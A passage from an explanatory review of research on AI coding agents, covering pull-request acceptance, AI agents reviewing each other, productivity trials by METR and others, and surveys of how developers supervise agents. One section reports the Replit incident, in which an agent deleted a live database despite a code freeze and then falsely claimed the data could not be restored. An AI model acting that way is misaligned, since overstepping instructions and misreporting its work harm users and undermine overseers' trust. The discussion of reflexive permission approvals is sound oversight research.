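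Rejections don't always reflect badly on the code either. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found clear evidence of a technical failure, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no evidence of a reason. They conclude that agent errors were not the main cause of rejection, but the true share of technical failures could be anywhere from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were also technical failures.

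### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. For Codex, this was true of 165 of 167 pull requests. We can't tell from the record whether the work needed no changes or nobody looked closely. In another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before the merge, so part of the accepted work was not the agent's.

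A review posted from a person's account may have been written by AI. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, reports that in the crewAI project, 220 of 283 agent pull requests carry a comment that AI agents wrote and a maintainer's account posted. In 162 of them, it was the only comment from anyone other than the pull request's author. The study also found that agents' pull requests won third-party approval less often than people's, but that approved pull requests from both groups merged at the same rate. Some people merged their own pull requests without approval.

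Reviewers' decisions vary too. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. A merge also happens before the code has had much chance to cause problems, so several researchers have tracked code after it was merged.

Kraishan found that projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's. However, all the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which supplied only 29% of the agents' pull requests, so Codex may have worked mostly in projects that rarely revert anything. Kraishan identified reverts by looking for commits with revert-style messages that touch the file the pull request changed most. This method misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without calling it a revert, and it may count a commit that undid somebody else's change to the same file.

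*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories. Agents' code did not need more maintenance overall than people's code, but more of that maintenance corrected faults. Agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses. Kraishan, however, found security warning signs in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than of people's (4.6%). He searched the added lines for suspicious patterns in three programming languages, which catches a hard-coded password but not a flaw that depends on the surrounding code.

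Disagreements like these are common. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study by Rahman and Shihab also found that changes to agents' code were more often corrections, but that developers modified it less often than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists choices that researchers have to make in each study, such as how long to follow the code and whether to compare it only within the same repository. Until researchers standardise these choices, readers will need to know the method to interpret a claim that agents' code lasts longer, or less long, than people's.

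### Agents that review other agents' pull requests

In many projects, agents now review pull requests written by agents. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests by the signatures that products leave in descriptions and the accounts that vendors control. Another agent, or the same product acting as a reviewer, had reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%).

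The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review. Most of the first group came from GitHub Copilot, which reviewed 166,442 of its own pull requests. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

These counts are minimums because the researchers discarded the 38% of candidate pull requests that lacked a reliable signature. The 8.8% applies only to the pull requests they could identify. They also collected no human reviews, so a person may also have reviewed the pull requests that an agent reviewed.

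Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote 58% to 65% more comments on average when they reviewed their own product's pull requests, mainly because a few of those pull requests drew a great many comments. The data don't show that products go easy on their own work. But the pull requests differed in size, language and project, and the study didn't measure whether any review was correct.

The more serious worry is that an author and a reviewer built on the same model may overlook the same bugs. GitHub records can't show whether this happens, since they rarely identify the model and nobody knows which bugs the pull requests contain. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known bugs in pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the author's model with reviewers that use a different one.

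### Cursor's effect on speed and complexity

Comparing individual pull requests can't show how an agent affects a project over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file.

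The team used difference-in-differences because a simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute to Cursor the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines of code a month before adopting Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect is the project's 500-line increase minus the other projects' 200-line increase, or 300 lines a month.

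For the comparison, the researchers matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but used the same main language and had similar activity in the preceding months. They then calculated, for every month after adoption,

effect = actual outcome − outcome predicted without Cursor

The prediction combines the project's usual level, the general trend for that month and changes in factors such as the number of contributors. The table shows the average effects, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

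| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −5.6% to +11.6% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4.4% to +58.4% |
| Warnings from a code-checking program | +30.3% | +17.8% to +44.0% |
| Duplicated code | +7.0% | −2.0% to +16.8% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27.5% to +57.4% |

The averages don't show how long each effect lasted. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but that increase had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

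Complexity here measures how hard the whole codebase is to follow, so it tends to rise as a project grows. In a second model that controlled for the project's size and its complexity in the previous month, Cursor added about 9% to complexity. The two models aren't directly comparable, but the second suggests that much of the 41.6% increase comes from having more code.

According to the paper's summary, the added warnings and complexity were major factors in the later slowdown. They probably don't fully explain it, because the paper estimates that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. He et al. consider it highly plausible that many developers got frustrated and used Cursor less.

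The causal claim holds only if the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other projects had they not adopted Cursor. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, which gives some support for this assumption. But a team might install Cursor because it is about to start a burst of work, and matching on past activity can't rule this out. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, when agents were much weaker.

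A later study of many agents, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), found that the effect on quality depended on the project. Warnings and complexity kept rising in projects with little AI configuration, but levelled off after an initial increase in those with more. The configuration files may have helped, although the controlled tests of AGENTS.md files found no consistent benefit. Teams that write careful instructions for an agent probably also review its work carefully, which could also explain the difference.

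### A deleted database

Some failures are too rare or too private to appear in these collections, and the only evidence is a report of a single case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records one from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeatedly told it to leave the code alone.

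The production database that Replit's agent deleted held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin saying he later found that the restore function worked. The incident record still lists "significant data loss", which would mislead a reader who stopped there.

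The record links to five news reports, but they rely heavily on Lemkin's own posts, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The best corroboration comes from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible".

The freeze was only a written rule. The agent had the access it needed to delete the database, and nothing in the environment stopped it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The case also shows that an agent's false report can add to the damage. If Lemkin had believed the report, he would have given up on recoverable data.

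When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. That statement doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did, because language models produce plausible explanations on request and nobody has checked this one against a record of what happened inside the model.

The case proves that this failure can happen, which is reason enough to block an agent's access to live data, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it happens. That would also require knowing how many similar sessions ended without a disaster. The session logs that Tang and colleagues studied give a rough idea for one group of users, with 11 episodes of lasting damage in 20,574 sessions, but that group includes few companies with live databases.

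### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes to the product around the model. The API, which other software uses to call the models directly, was not affected.

| Change | In effect | What users experienced | Why it got through |
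|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent answers | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition | The bug appeared only after an hour's idleness, and two unrelated changes hid it |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | The tests before release did not include the one that later showed a drop |

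The second change is the clearest example of a fault that ordinary evaluations miss. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, to save money. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn after that. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session and works without a break would never trigger this bug. The change that introduced it also passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and another change, to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

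The brevity instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in its final response. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Such a small effect is easy to miss. An evaluation as noisy as Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses would need more than 1,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

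The evaluations did detect the loss from the first change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind, and a better benchmark would not have corrected that misjudgment.

Users' logs showed a change in Claude Code's behavior before Anthropic explained it. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. This matches the symptoms Anthropic explained, although its account doesn't confirm everything in her report. An audit like this can't rule out that a change in the user's tasks caused the shift, but it covers long, interrupted sessions that benchmarks leave out.

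Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore giving its reviewer access to more repositories, but we can't estimate how many other bugs it would catch from a test on one known bug.

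## Field trials and surveys of developers

Researchers need to study people directly to find out whether agents save time, whether reviewers catch the agents' mistakes and whether anyone reads approval prompts. Logs and pull requests can't show how long the same work would have taken without the agent, or whether anyone read a change before merging it.

### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

The best-known trial is now dated. METR ran it between February and June 2025, and the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

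Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each issue. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time. The tasks were fixed before the coin flip because AI can increase the number of commits or lines of code without more work getting done.

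change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A developer can do a task only once, so the trial couldn't pair results the way harness comparisons do. The researchers instead used the forecasts to adjust for each task's difficulty.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with AI allowed, but the developers would think it took 48.

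One weakness is that the developers timed themselves and knew which condition they were in. But they thought AI was helping, so any resulting bias in their timekeeping would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the interval almost reaches zero. There is stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect, since even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

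The result applies to developers who knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and reached no conclusion on the other ten.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these estimates, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

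| Trial and developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a swing from +19% to −18% would happen only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. Some of the swing could come from which ten developers returned. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

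The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

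If developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, a trial will understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts the total from 10 hours to 7.5, or by 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the total for the remaining seven falls from 7 hours to 6, or by 14%.

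An independent reanalysis of the trial's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this account. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were mostly of that kind, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

After tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, some developers were less likely to finish the ones without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Some also said the quality of their work differed between conditions, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the completion times weren't always for comparable work.

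The time a developer spends on a task is hard to measure when agents run in the background. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another for the 40 minutes it runs. The agent looks slow if she counts those minutes towards the first task and fast if she leaves them out, even if switching between the tasks delayed the second.

The tools also change while a trial is running. If a trial lasts several months and allows the latest tools, its result is an average over several models and harnesses, and developers may be using none of them by the time it is published. Freezing the versions would make the result easier to interpret but even more dated.

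METR considered several new designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with AI or without it would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to reach the same precision. METR also considered giving everyone the same task.

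### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8/4.4).

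In this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back tasks. However, it measures only what a newer model adds to an older one, not what AI adds to unaided work. It also covers a single task with a clear numerical goal, which may suit agents better than most programming does. A large saving in time can accompany a small difference in the final result if most of the improvement comes early.

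In an earlier trial, in 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers a fixed task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI features reduced the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The engineers used Google's internal tools from summer 2024, and Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for other tools or later years.

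Randomised trials can also compare ways of supervising an agent. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) gave 16 people the same coding agent and tasks, and showed eight of them, chosen at random, a graph of the project alongside the chat. A trial with eight people per group can reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 1.5 standard deviations or more.

Trials inside companies are more realistic, but their results conflict. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, cites some randomised field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests and others that found a significant increase. The number of pull requests is also a doubtful measure, since a developer can split the same work into more of them.

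Pooling the studies doesn't settle the matter, because trials with conflicting productivity results may not have measured the same thing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 suitable productivity studies, ten of them randomised, but nine measured time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research, while a typical study used five.

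Coding agents can also reduce the time spent writing code but increase the time spent reviewing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain didn't fully carry through to software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Because the firms chose when to adopt the tools, this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. However, a trial that measured only the time taken to write the code would miss the extra review work.

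### Speed, value and what people report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover work that nobody would agree to do without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

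People can give both answers without contradicting themselves, because AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose a developer fixes a bug in four hours that would have taken six, then has an agent build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten. She has done 16 hours' worth of work in five, a speedup of 3.2 times. But she would not have built the dashboard without AI, and the speedup on the bug, the task that mattered, was 1.5 times. Epoch AI likewise says that estimates based on the code engineers produce with AI give an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

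Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the gap in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, although their work may also differ from that of other groups. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

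Looking back, respondents also put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. The trial involved different people and measures, so it doesn't refute the respondents' estimate, but it is a reason to treat the 2026 figures with similar caution. In July 2026, METR still said that an accurate experiment with and without AI was very difficult to run.

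### How 203 developers supervise their agents

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of them in the United States. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports the survey, which covered supervision instead of speed.

| Practice or opinion | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Require approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
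| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Inspect diffs when reviewing the agent's code | 56% |
| Rely on automated tests when reviewing the agent's code | 38% |
| Agree that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code | 69% |

Half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

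The survey also compared how carefully developers reviewed code with how carefully they approved actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The 6-point difference could easily be chance, but by a rough calculation the data are also consistent with a rate up to 19 points lower among careful reviewers, so the survey doesn't show that the two habits are unrelated.

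The 61% may be less worrying than it sounds, because it includes any developer who often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The most common kind was access to the internet or connected tools (36%), which is often harmless. But even for the least common, reading secrets or other sensitive files, the figure was 21%.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve more freely may run into more problems, so the association doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

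Surveys like this one now have to screen out machine-written answers. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 of 583 submissions because they arrived implausibly fast. They later rejected another submission in which one answer began "A strong survey response would be:". The screening may have removed some honest answers, but the main results were in the same direction in both groups of recruits, including the group that had no exclusions for speed.

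### Watching people approve

All of these habits are self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own work. Screen recordings help only partly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers working with an agent, points out that an open window or a moving cursor doesn't prove that the developer is reading.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most prompts concern safe commands and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which is stronger evidence that people avoid the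 decision.

To test whether people read permission prompts, an evaluator needs a prompt with a known right answer. In the experiment used in Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human approval, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

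With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points, but the setting may matter much more. Developers at work might be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if files disappeared. They might also be less careful, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were plainly dangerous. The decline over a session fits fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default, so a replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the result would be valuable.

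Besides inattention, bad approvals can result from automatic approval and uninformative prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action without close review. Showing people what a command would change, as a diff does for code, might help them judge it.

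*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies stopped fewer of the actions that overstepped than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of those actions when the agent asked. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against building permission settings from a user's past approvals, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.
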